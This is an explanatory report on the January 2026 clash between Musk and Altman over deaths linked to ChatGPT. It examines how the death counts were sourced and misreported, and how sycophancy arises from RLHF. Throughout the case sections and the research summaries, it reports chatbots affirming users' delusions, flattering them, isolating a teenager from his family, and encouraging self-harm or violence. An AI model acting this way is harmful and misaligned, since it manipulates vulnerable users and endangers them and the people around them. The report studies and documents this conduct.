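# The January 2026 exchange between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over deaths linked to ChatGPT and Tesla Autopilot

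## What did Musk and Altman say to each other?

In January 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told his followers on the social network X to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT, the chatbot made by OpenAI. He was quoting a claim that linked ChatGPT to nine deaths. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day by defending the company's efforts to protect its users. He then wrote that more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars. He also alluded to decisions about Grok, Musk's chatbot.

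"Linked" here means that a lawsuit, a relative, an official or a news report has connected a death with a product. Such a link doesn't establish whether the product caused the death, and a short exchange on X could hardly establish that either.

### The posts of 19 and 20 January

On Monday 19 January, a day before Altman joined in, Musk shared a news report about a murder-suicide by a man who had held delusional conversations with ChatGPT. "This is diabolical," he wrote, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026). He said ChatGPT had "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide" and that a safe AI must seek the truth and "not pander to delusions".

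That statement presented the cause as fact, although Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* described the case only as allegedly linked to heavy use of the chatbot. It also alleged a specific fault, pandering to delusions, which is an extreme form of what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong or unwell.

The figure of nine deaths came from the account DogeDesigner, which Gizbot's *Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT* describes as a crypto-focused influencer. Under the word "BREAKING", DogeDesigner wrote that ChatGPT had "been linked to 9 deaths tied to its use", and that in five cases its interactions "are alleged to have led to death by suicide", among both teenagers and adults. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths?* gives the full wording. DogeDesigner named no source for the numbers, and Forbes could not verify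 them.

Early on Tuesday 20 January, according to Business Insider's *The gloves are off in the feud*, Musk reposted this, adding only, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." His advice went much further than the claim he was reposting, since it covered everyone's relatives and friends, whatever their age or state of mind. He did not mention that he sells a competing chatbot.

Altman answered within hours. He quoted Musk's warning in his own post, according to *Sam Altman Slams Elon Musk, Tesla Over Autopilot Crash Deaths* (Shaikh, 2026). The San Francisco news site SFist printed the fullest text of Altman's post.

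### Altman's reply, point by point

Altman opened by writing that Musk sometimes complains that ChatGPT is "too restrictive" and then "in cases like this" claims "it's too relaxed". SFist took "too restrictive" as a reference to Musk's attacks on ChatGPT as too "woke". The two complaints contradict each other only if they concern the same behaviour. A chatbot could refuse too many political questions and still agree too readily with someone who is losing touch with reality, which was the subject of Musk's Monday post.

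Altman then wrote that "almost a billion people use" ChatGPT and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". He left readers to infer that, among so many people, some will be in crisis whatever software they use, and so some will die by suicide without the chatbot having contributed. He did not say that this was true of any of the nine deaths. In *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, Frank Landymore, a writer for the technology site Futurism, said the remark came close to dismissing the deaths as a by-product of popularity, and contrasted it with OpenAI's own acknowledgement that around 500,000 users a week have conversations showing signs of psychosis. Some deaths are likely among so many users in any event, but a small flaw in the chatbot would also reach a very large number of vulnerable people.

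Altman was conciliatory about responsibility, writing that OpenAI felt "huge responsibility to do the best we can" and would keep trying "to get this right". He called the cases "tragic and complicated situations that deserve to be treated with respect", which was also a rebuke to Musk for using them. He said the task was "genuinely hard" because OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while its "guardrails" still let everyone else benefit. This report calls guardrails "safeguards", a term that covers everything meant to stop a chatbot from harming its users, from the model's training to age checks and crisis messages.

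This is the most substantial part of Altman's reply. A safeguard that catches more dangerous conversations will also interrupt more harmless ones, so a company has to choose how sensitive to make it. Altman described that choice but did not defend OpenAI's. He also acknowledged responsibility without admitting legal fault. His post did not mention any of the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI (civil cases in which relatives or an estate claim that someone's fault caused a death). Business Insider counted at least eight at the time.

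Then he turned to Tesla. "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot", he wrote. Like DogeDesigner, he gave no source, and the "apparently" suggests he was repeating a number he had not checked. His figure is about twice the "more than two dozen" fatal incidents that Gizbot quoted from a 2024 report by the US road-safety regulator.

Altman added a personal impression to the figure. He said he had ridden in a car using Autopilot only once, "some time ago", and had thought it was "far from a safe thing" for Tesla to have released. One ride, on an unknown date and in an unspecified version of the software, is very weak evidence about a system that Tesla has changed repeatedly, and Altman offered his view only as a "first thought". He was objecting to Tesla's decision to release the system, and OpenAI faces the same kind of objection over ChatGPT.

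Altman added, "I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions", but did not name any. Readers that week would probably have thought of the sexualised pictures of real people, some of them minors, that users had been making with Grok without the subjects' consent. Four days earlier, California's attorney general had ordered xAI, the Musk company behind Grok, to stop producing and distributing such images, Complex noted. Altman's plural "decisions" could also refer to other episodes.

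Altman closed with a jibe, "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far." The phrase, common in online political argument, means that people tend to accuse others of what they do themselves. Applied to Musk, it implies that a man whose cars and chatbot have harmed people is in no position to warn anyone about ChatGPT. That may be a fair point about Musk, but it has no bearing on whether his warning was sound. Both men's products could be dangerous, and a parent deciding whether a teenager should use ChatGPT learns nothing from Tesla's safety record.

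### What news reports got wrong

News outlets misreported parts of this short, public exchange. The most common error was in the number of deaths. DogeDesigner claimed nine deaths, five of them alleged suicides, but SFist reported "nine suicide deaths". LatestLY's *Sam Altman Fires Back at Elon Musk Over ChatGPT Death Remarks* listed nine deaths "along with" five alleged suicides, which a reader could easily add up to fourteen. NDTV changed the verb, writing that the post alleged ChatGPT "had caused" nine deaths, where DogeDesigner had written "linked".

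Altman's references to "cases like this" and "tragic and complicated situations" conceded that there had been deaths, but he neither confirmed nor disputed that there were nine, and he expressed no view on what part ChatGPT had played in them. SFist also inaccurately described him as "owning the death figure".

Altman is sometimes quoted as calling Musk's claim "oversimplified and misleading", but the phrase does not appear in his post as SFist printed it, or in the detailed accounts by Complex, NDTV, Business Insider and Gizbot. The closest wording is in TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026), which says Altman insisted that acknowledging real harm "doesn't require oversimplifying the problem". TechRadar did not put those words in quotation marks or say on what occasion he said them. There is no good evidence that Altman used the phrase "oversimplified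 and misleading", and it is safest to treat it as someone's summary that was later presented as a quotation.

Some outlets attributed more to Altman than he wrote. Firstpost's *Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he mentioned the controversy over Grok's non-consensual sexual imagery, but he wrote only of "some of the Grok decisions". Gizbot reported that he considered Autopilot unsafe "in its early form", a qualification he did not make. LatestLY reported in its headline that he said Autopilot "resulted in" 50 deaths, which is stronger than his phrase "crashes related to Autopilot" and omits his "apparently".

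Two smaller errors concern the circumstances of the exchange. TechRadar wrote that Musk had shared a link to an article, but he had shared DogeDesigner's post. This matters because an article would at least have had a reporter and an editor. Singh (2026), in the Indian outlet NewsX, wrote that the exchange began on Wednesday, but the posts are dated Tuesday 20 January.

### Whether Musk answered

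Complex reported that Musk "did not appear to respond", and representatives of the two men did not immediately comment to Business Insider. Gizbot noted that Musk has long argued that Autopilot saves lives by reducing human error.

Musk had compared Grok favourably with ChatGPT before the exchange, in testimony that became public five weeks after it. In a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) for his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that nobody had died by suicide because of Grok, "but apparently they have because of ChatGPT". The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has ‘Cleaner Track Record’* quoted the line, and the OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the news to 27 February 2026. Musk gave the testimony in September 2025, according to Particle.news'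 *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* (2026), four months before he warned people off ChatGPT, so it was not a reply to Altman. The comparison also does not account for how many people use each chatbot, a point Altman raised in ChatGPT's defence.

When the case came to trial in the spring, the judge kept the wider argument out of the courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she told the parties, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial*. OpenAI's lawyer did suggest to Musk that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist content. Musk answered that reading such material does not make the reader racist or sexist, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). This was about as close as he came to answering the jibe about Grok, and it did not concern any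 of the deaths.

The two men were trading insults on X again by July 2026, this time over which of them was misleading investors. The posts collected in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) don't mention ChatGPT's users or Tesla's drivers.

Altman later returned to the subject. By October 2026 he was saying that OpenAI relies on expert guidance about users at risk of suicide, and that the experts are unsure how best to handle such crises. This is close to his January remark that the problem was "genuinely hard." Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that the journalist Laura Reiley rejected this answer and urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before she died by suicide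 in February 2025.

### The two men

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several others in 2015, when Musk was already running Tesla and SpaceX and Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory whose stated aim was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that one early motive was reportedly to keep Google from monopolizing the technology. OpenAI announced at its launch that Musk had committed to eventually donate as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He gave far less, either the $38 million he has cited in his lawsuit or the figure of about $44.8 million that Particle.news took from his deposition.

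The partnership broke down over control. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) dates the rift to 2017, when Musk proposed taking full control of OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates a takeover offer to 2018 and says Musk considered merging the laboratory into Tesla. Altman and other early members of OpenAI refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

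When Musk left OpenAI, he cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek argues that evidence at the 2026 trial undermined this explanation, and that Musk left because he could not be in charge. But the conflict of interest did exist. In 2017, while still on OpenAI's board, Musk had recruited one of its researchers, Andrej Karpathy, to lead Tesla's work on self-driving. Musk testified that Karpathy was already planning to leave OpenAI, but Greg Brockman, another of its founders, contradicted him. A former OpenAI researcher had therefore led part of the development of the driving software that Altman attacked in 2026.

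Musk was criticizing OpenAI's safety before ChatGPT or his own AI company existed. In 2019 OpenAI moved to a "capped profit" structure and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The next year Musk wrote that his confidence in its safety was "not high", as Fortune (2022) later recalled. This counts somewhat against the idea that he took up the subject only to hurt a competitor. By April 2023, however, he was planning a competitor called TruthGPT, as Fortune (2023) reported, and in his post of 19 January 2026 he said a safe AI must be "truth-seeking". He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission. He was still competing with OpenAI and fighting it in court when he posted his warning about ChatGPT.

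### The four products

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The user types or speaks, and a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, writes a reply. People use it for homework, programming, companionship and talking about their troubles, so OpenAI cannot know in advance what a conversation will be about or what state the user is in.

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver must stay attentive and remains responsible for what the car does. Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets as well but still requires a supervising driver. In the week before the exchange, Musk had announced that this system would move from a one-time purchase at $8,000 to a subscription. Altman mentioned only Autopilot. Some coverage, including The Independent's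 and Landymore's, used the term "self-driving" for Tesla's software or technology, which does not distinguish between the two systems and suggests a car that needs no driver.

Grok, which xAI released in 2023, is a chatbot and image generator built into X. Tesla has also put it in its cars. Landymore describes its selling point as being unfiltered and seldom refusing a request. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026.

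## Which nine deaths were meant, and is the number right?

DogeDesigner's figure was close to the public record but about two months out of date. It matches a tally Futurism published in mid-November 2025, when lawsuits, relatives and reporters had linked nine deaths to ChatGPT. By 20 January 2026, when Musk reposted the figure, the same method gave at least eleven. All eleven links were allegations, and no court had ruled on any of them.

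### Where the figure came from

Most of the cases had been in the news for months, so the figure could be right even though Forbes, as Gizbot noted, had not verified it.

The closest published match is Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, which counted "nine publicly-reported deaths tied specifically to ChatGPT". Five of the nine were suicides alleged in lawsuits, two by teenagers and three by adults. The article appeared about a week after families filed a batch of suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. It compared the chatbot with a drink that the restaurant chain Panera withdrew after lawsuits over at least two deaths.

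DogeDesigner's post has the same two numbers and similar wording. Harrison Dupré's headline has "now linked", and DogeDesigner wrote "has now been linked". Both writers describe the deaths as "tied" to ChatGPT and mention that the suicides included teenagers as well as adults. The article, or something derived from it, is therefore the most likely origin of the post. This isn't proof, because anyone who added up the same public cases that autumn would have reached the same numbers.

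Harrison Dupré's own total is slightly inconsistent. The article accounts for eight deaths: the five in the lawsuits, a man named Alex Taylor, and a mother and son in Connecticut, Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg. The photo caption says "at least eight". The article also repeats a physician's remark that ChatGPT's toll was four times that of Panera's lemonade, which also makes eight. The ninth person is probably Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother wrote about her death in The New York Times in August. Harrison Dupré credits that newspaper with revealing some of the deaths but does not mention Rottenberg.

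The Independent's report on the exchange gives this reading some support, because it described the nine deaths as "including a murder suicide". But DogeDesigner's post did not mention a murder-suicide, so the newspaper may have inferred it from what Musk had posted the day before.

Other counts from the same months reached different totals. At the end of August 2025, the essay *ChatGPT Will Watch You Die* counted three deaths: Adams, Soelberg and a Californian teenager, Adam Raine. It left out Rottenberg and Taylor, although the press had already covered both. An entry in the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025), which software wrote from press coverage in November, also gives three deaths but ties them to a single update of ChatGPT. In December, Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025)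 counted "at least eight", one fewer than the site's figure a month earlier. Futurism did not list the names behind either number or explain how it decided which deaths to include.

### The deaths on record by 20 January 2026

The table lists the deaths in the order they happened. The last column gives allegations by relatives, lawyers or reporters, which OpenAI may dispute.

| Who died | Age | When | Who made the link public | What they allege |
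|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Rottenberg | 29 | February 2025 | Her mother, in a newspaper essay, August 2025 | She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, and it helped her hide from others how severe the crisis was |
| Adam Raine | 16 | 11 April 2025 | His parents, in a suit, August 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents |
| Alex Taylor | 35 | April 2025 | The press, June 2025 | He had a breakdown centred on ChatGPT, during which police killed him |
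| Sam Nelson | 19 | May 2025 | The press, January 2026 | ChatGPT gave him advice about drugs before he died of an overdose |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | June 2025 | His family, in a suit, November 2025 | He asked ChatGPT for help, and it gave him information about suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | July 2025 | His parents, in a suit, November 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged him and did not intervene when he described his plan |
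| Joshua Enneking | 26 | August 2025 | His family, in a suit, November 2025 | He told ChatGPT about his plans, and it did not get him help |
| Suzanne Adams | 83 | 5 August 2025 | The press, August 2025; her estate, in a suit, December 2025 | ChatGPT confirmed her son's delusions about her, and he killed her |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 56 | 5 August 2025 | The press, August 2025 | ChatGPT confirmed his delusions, and he died by suicide after killing his mother |
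| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | August 2025 | His wife, in a suit, November 2025 | He came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious and had a breakdown before he died by suicide |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | Found dead 2 November 2025 | His mother, in a suit, January 2026 | ChatGPT romanticized death in long, intimate conversations |

The evidence in nearly all these cases is chat logs that relatives found afterwards. Police and coroners seldom record what someone typed to a chatbot, so the public usually learns of a death's possible link to one only if a relative opens the account and then speaks to a lawyer or a reporter.

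### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, first asked ChatGPT ordinary questions about universities, admissions and politics, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. He soon began confiding in it. In March 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, then added that his brother might be one too, but was friends only with what Adam showed him.

ChatGPT replied that Adam's brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see". It wrote that it had seen "the darkest thoughts, the fear, the tenderness" and was "still your friend". Adam died by suicide a few weeks later. *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*, part of the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms attributed to AI, dates the incident to 11 April and lists the model he had been using as GPT-4o.

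His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them how he felt. The March exchange bears most directly on the last allegation. When Adam said that he hid things from his brother, ChatGPT presented itself as the one who already knew about them, whereas a friend might have suggested that he stop hiding them.

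The family released these passages, presumably choosing some of the most damaging it could find. A few hundred words from months of conversation can't show how ChatGPT usually answered him, but they do show that the alleged behaviour occurred at least once. In that respect, the evidence for this link is stronger than a relative's impression that someone had been using a chatbot too much.

### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

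Suzanne Adams was 83 and lived in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former marketing executive, believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and he discussed this belief with ChatGPT. Her estate blames the published conversations, in which she took no part, for her death.

The Wall Street Journal reported the exchanges, and *ChatGPT Will Watch You Die* retells several of them. When Soelberg wrote that his mother was pumping psychedelic drugs through the vents of his car, ChatGPT called this "a deeply serious event" and added, "I believe you". It said a receipt for Chinese food contained "demonic sigils". It treated his mother's anger over a printer as evidence that she was "protecting a surveillance asset", and it prompted him to test whether she was a spy. On 5 August 2025 police found mother and son dead at her home. Soelberg had killed her and then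 died by suicide.

Musk's claim that ChatGPT "convinced a guy" to commit the crime goes beyond what the published exchanges show. None of the replies quoted above suggests harming Adams. They do repeatedly affirm the false belief that seems to have led Soelberg to kill her, which links the chats to the crime unusually closely. It is much harder to know whether he would have acted on that belief without ChatGPT's agreement.

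The deaths in Greenwich differ from Raine's in ways that matter for both safety and counting. Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide, so a system that detects suicidal language and responds with a crisis message might at least have flagged his conversations. The alleged fault in Soelberg's case is sycophancy. In the exchanges quoted here, he wrote about poison and spies, which a safeguard built to detect suicidal users could miss, and the person in greatest danger was not the user.

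Harrison Dupré wrote in the tally that Soelberg shot his mother, but she died of blunt-force injuries. The mistake doesn't affect the total, but it suggests that Harrison Dupré compiled the tally quickly from other outlets' reporting.

### The suits of November 2025

The five suicides in DogeDesigner's post are almost certainly Raine's and the four in the suits of 6 November. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the two groups of lawyers behind the suits, announced them as "seven ChatGPT suicide lawsuits", but only four of the seven concern people who died. In the other three, living plaintiffs are suing over breakdowns and other harm that they blame on the chatbot. Counting all seven as suicides and adding Raine's would give eight instead of five.

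Ortutay (2025), in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, began with the youngest of the four, Amaurie Lacey of Georgia. His family alleges that he turned to ChatGPT for help and that it told him how to die. The parents of Zane Shamblin, from Texas, say their son described his plan to ChatGPT as he was about to carry it out, and that the chatbot "reinforced his despair" when it should have intervened, according to The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025). Joshua Enneking's family, in Florida, also says he disclosed his plans and that no help came.

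Joe Ceccanti's case is closer to Soelberg's. Ceccanti, who lived in Oregon, had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before he became convinced it was conscious. His wife says he then used it compulsively, had a psychotic breakdown and went into hospital twice before he died by suicide.

These four cases are less independent than they look. The same lawyers filed them on the same day with the same central charge, that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o without enough testing. Lawyers preparing a group of suits look for clients with similar stories, so the similarity between the complaints is weak evidence of a pattern among users in general. The individual chat logs are better evidence, but each has to be judged separately.

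### Deaths known only from relatives and the press

By 20 January, nobody had sued over the deaths of Rottenberg, Taylor and Nelson, which reporters or relatives had made public. These three cases show how broadly the word "linked" can be used.

Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, said ChatGPT repeatedly advised her daughter to seek professional help, and she did not claim that it urged her to die. About two months before her death, Rottenberg told her parents she was suicidal. Reiley complained that ChatGPT helped her daughter hide how severe the crisis was and had no means of alerting anyone, as a human therapist might have done. Counting this death with Raine's treats a failure to prevent a suicide and the alleged encouragement of one as the same kind of link.

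Alex Taylor, who had bipolar disorder, had a breakdown that centred on ChatGPT. Police killed him in Florida in April 2025, in a confrontation he had sought. Harrison Dupré describes the death as a suicide. A strict count might leave it out because someone else killed him. This is one reason suicide totals vary.

Sam Nelson's death is the least like the others. The 19-year-old from California died of an overdose in May 2025, after asking ChatGPT about drugs over many months. The news site SFGate first reported his death in January 2026, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Nobody alleges that he meant to die. The complaint is about dangerous advice, which has little to do with suicidal feelings or delusions, so a tally limited to mental-health crises could reasonably exclude him.

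### Austin Gordon

The other case to emerge in January was Austin Gordon's. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued on 12 January (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387*), eight days before Musk's warning. Gordon, who lived in Colorado, had used ChatGPT for a long time, apparently without harm. According to the suit, this changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and he began to treat the chatbot as a confidant and a kind of therapist.

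Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026), which sets out the suit's allegations, reports that on 28 August 2025, two days after the Raines sued, Gordon asked ChatGPT about Adam Raine's death. ChatGPT first dismissed the story as rumour. When Gordon produced evidence, it called the boy's death a "collapse of every safeguard". Gordon then wrote that ChatGPT's messages to Raine reminded him of how it talked to him. ChatGPT agreed that such intimacy could go wrong, and assured him that it was "aware of the danger".

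In October Gordon began a conversation that ran to 289 pages. His mother alleges that in it ChatGPT described death as peaceful and turned his favourite children's book into a "suicide lullaby". Futurism read the whole conversation and found that ChatGPT had referred him to a suicide hotline only once. This link is better documented than most because a reporter outside the lawsuit has read more than the passages that lawyers selected.

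Gordon was also seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist regularly. OpenAI could cite this as a sign that he was already seriously unwell, and his family could answer that the chatbot was undermining his treatment. In CBS News's *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, OpenAI called the death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings.

### How the total depends on the rule

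The deaths in these cases can be totaled under several rules, both as of mid-November, when Harrison Dupré counted, and as of the day of Musk's post.

| Deaths included | Mid-November 2025 | 20 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides alleged in a suit against OpenAI | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| All deaths over which someone had sued OpenAI | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Suicides of users, from suits, relatives or the press | 8 | 9 |
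| All deaths of users, from the same sources | 8 | 10 |
| All deaths of users and of people they killed | 9 | 11 |

The uncertainty in the first two rows comes from a single lawsuit. Futurism wrote in January that at least eight pending suits blamed ChatGPT for a death, but did not list them. Seven are easy to identify: those over Raine, Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking, Ceccanti, Adams and Gordon. The eighth is probably a separate claim over Soelberg's own death. If it is over someone else's death, the totals in the last three rows are each at least one too low.

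Only the last row gives nine for November, and it also gives five suicides in lawsuits, the other number in DogeDesigner's post. Nine also appears in the January column, as the number of users who had died by suicide if Taylor is included. DogeDesigner cannot have meant that count, because he put the suicides at five. SFist misread the post when it reported "nine suicide deaths", but its figure happened to match a defensible count of the suicides known by then.

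The number five also helps to date the figure. It was the correct count of suicides alleged in lawsuits from 6 November, when the four new families joined the Raines in suing, until 12 January at the latest, when Gordon's mother sued. When DogeDesigner posted the numbers under the word "BREAKING" on 20 January, that count had been too low for at least eight days, and the numbers were probably about two months old.

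Adams belongs in a count of all the deaths ChatGPT may have contributed to, but not in a measure of how dangerous it is to its users. Musk's warning about "loved ones" arguably fits the wider count, since a family can be at risk from a relative's delusions as well as their despair. Harrison Dupré evidently included her, because without her the cases known in November come to eight.

Nine was an accurate count of alleged links in November but too low by January. DogeDesigner was right to write "linked" and "alleged", because the claims had not been tested in court. But the post gave no names, so readers could not tell that the nine included a woman killed by her son and, probably, a woman whom ChatGPT had urged to get help.

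The January total was also bound to grow, because families often come forward long after a death. Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, died by suicide in 2025, but the claim that ChatGPT had fed her religious delusions didn't reach the press until July 2026, when *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported her family's lawsuit. A 24-year-old Canadian woman may also have died before January 2026. Her mother sued in June 2026, according to *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

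*Смерть за смертю після розмов із ChatGPT* (InternetUA, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Futurism had connected ChatGPT with more than 20 deaths. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to users and the public. Thirty of those were new suits over a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, so the number of suits was by then a poor guide to the number of users harmed.

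## How could a chatbot contribute to a death?

A chatbot can only write to its user, so it can contribute to a death only by changing what that person believes, knows or decides, or who else they talk to. It might agree with a dangerous belief, supply dangerous information, take the place of friends and clinicians, drop its safeguards as a conversation goes on, or carry a dark theme from one session into the next. Researchers have tested most of these possibilities on chatbots but few on people, and it would be unethical to expose suicidal people to a chatbot to see whether it harmed them.

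### Why chatbots agree too much

Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the reply they prefer from each of many pairs. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score replies, and the company adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the chatbot learns to agree.

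Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the chance of reply y to message x becomes

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

π₀ is the reply's chance before this training, r is its score, β is how strongly the training pushes towards high scores, and Z is a constant that makes the chances add up to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a larger average weight, e^(βr), than correcting ones. If a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and agreeing replies have twice the average weight of correcting ones, it will agree 33% of the time afterwards (0.4 out of 1.2). A model that never agreed with the mistake before training would not start to, because the training only multiplies existing chances.

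Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made the answers more sycophantic. On the other 60% to 70%, it made them more truthful. These results may not apply to ChatGPT conversations about suicide, because the test used quiz questions and OpenAI's own reward models may behave differently.

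Human raters seem to like agreement less than the usual account implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets of human choices between replies. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In the dataset with the weakest preference, the two figures were almost equal. The preference was often largest when the user was right.

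When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. Annotators whom another project had recruited from five countries to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. How much a chatbot learns to flatter users may therefore depend a good deal on whose preferences the company collects.

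### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company said that besides flattering people, the new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked harmless, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

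OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

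The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can make a real product more sycophantic, but it explains little about the deaths. The update lasted about five days, and Adam Raine had died almost two weeks before its release. The families' complaints mostly concern GPT-4o in general, and OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version of the same model. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and called them rare.

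### What agreement does to people

The best experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those given one that would disagree, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

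Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, thought its answers were better, and were more willing to use it again. This helps explain why OpenAI's trial users liked the April update. The effect held regardless of people's personality or attitude to AI, which suggests that the risk isn't limited to unusually suggestible users.

However, the researchers chose low-stakes quarrels and measured people's stated intentions immediately after the chat. Feeling a little too sure of having been right in an argument is very different from believing that your mother is poisoning you. The experiments show that a chatbot's agreement can shift a person's judgement, but not that it can produce a delusion or a suicidal wish.

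### Delusions

Reported cases of users' false beliefs growing during long chats have become known as "AI psychosis", a term that *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) traces to a 2023 article by Østergaard. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) names sycophancy as the main mechanism. A sycophantic chatbot supplies reasons for a belief like Stein-Erik Soelberg's, which a friend or relative would normally contradict.

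*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of such conversations. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose relatives reported it, and used a language model to label 391,562 messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or implied that it was conscious.

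The researchers checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven messages. It did worse with the 82 messages about harming others, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusing the two figures.) One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

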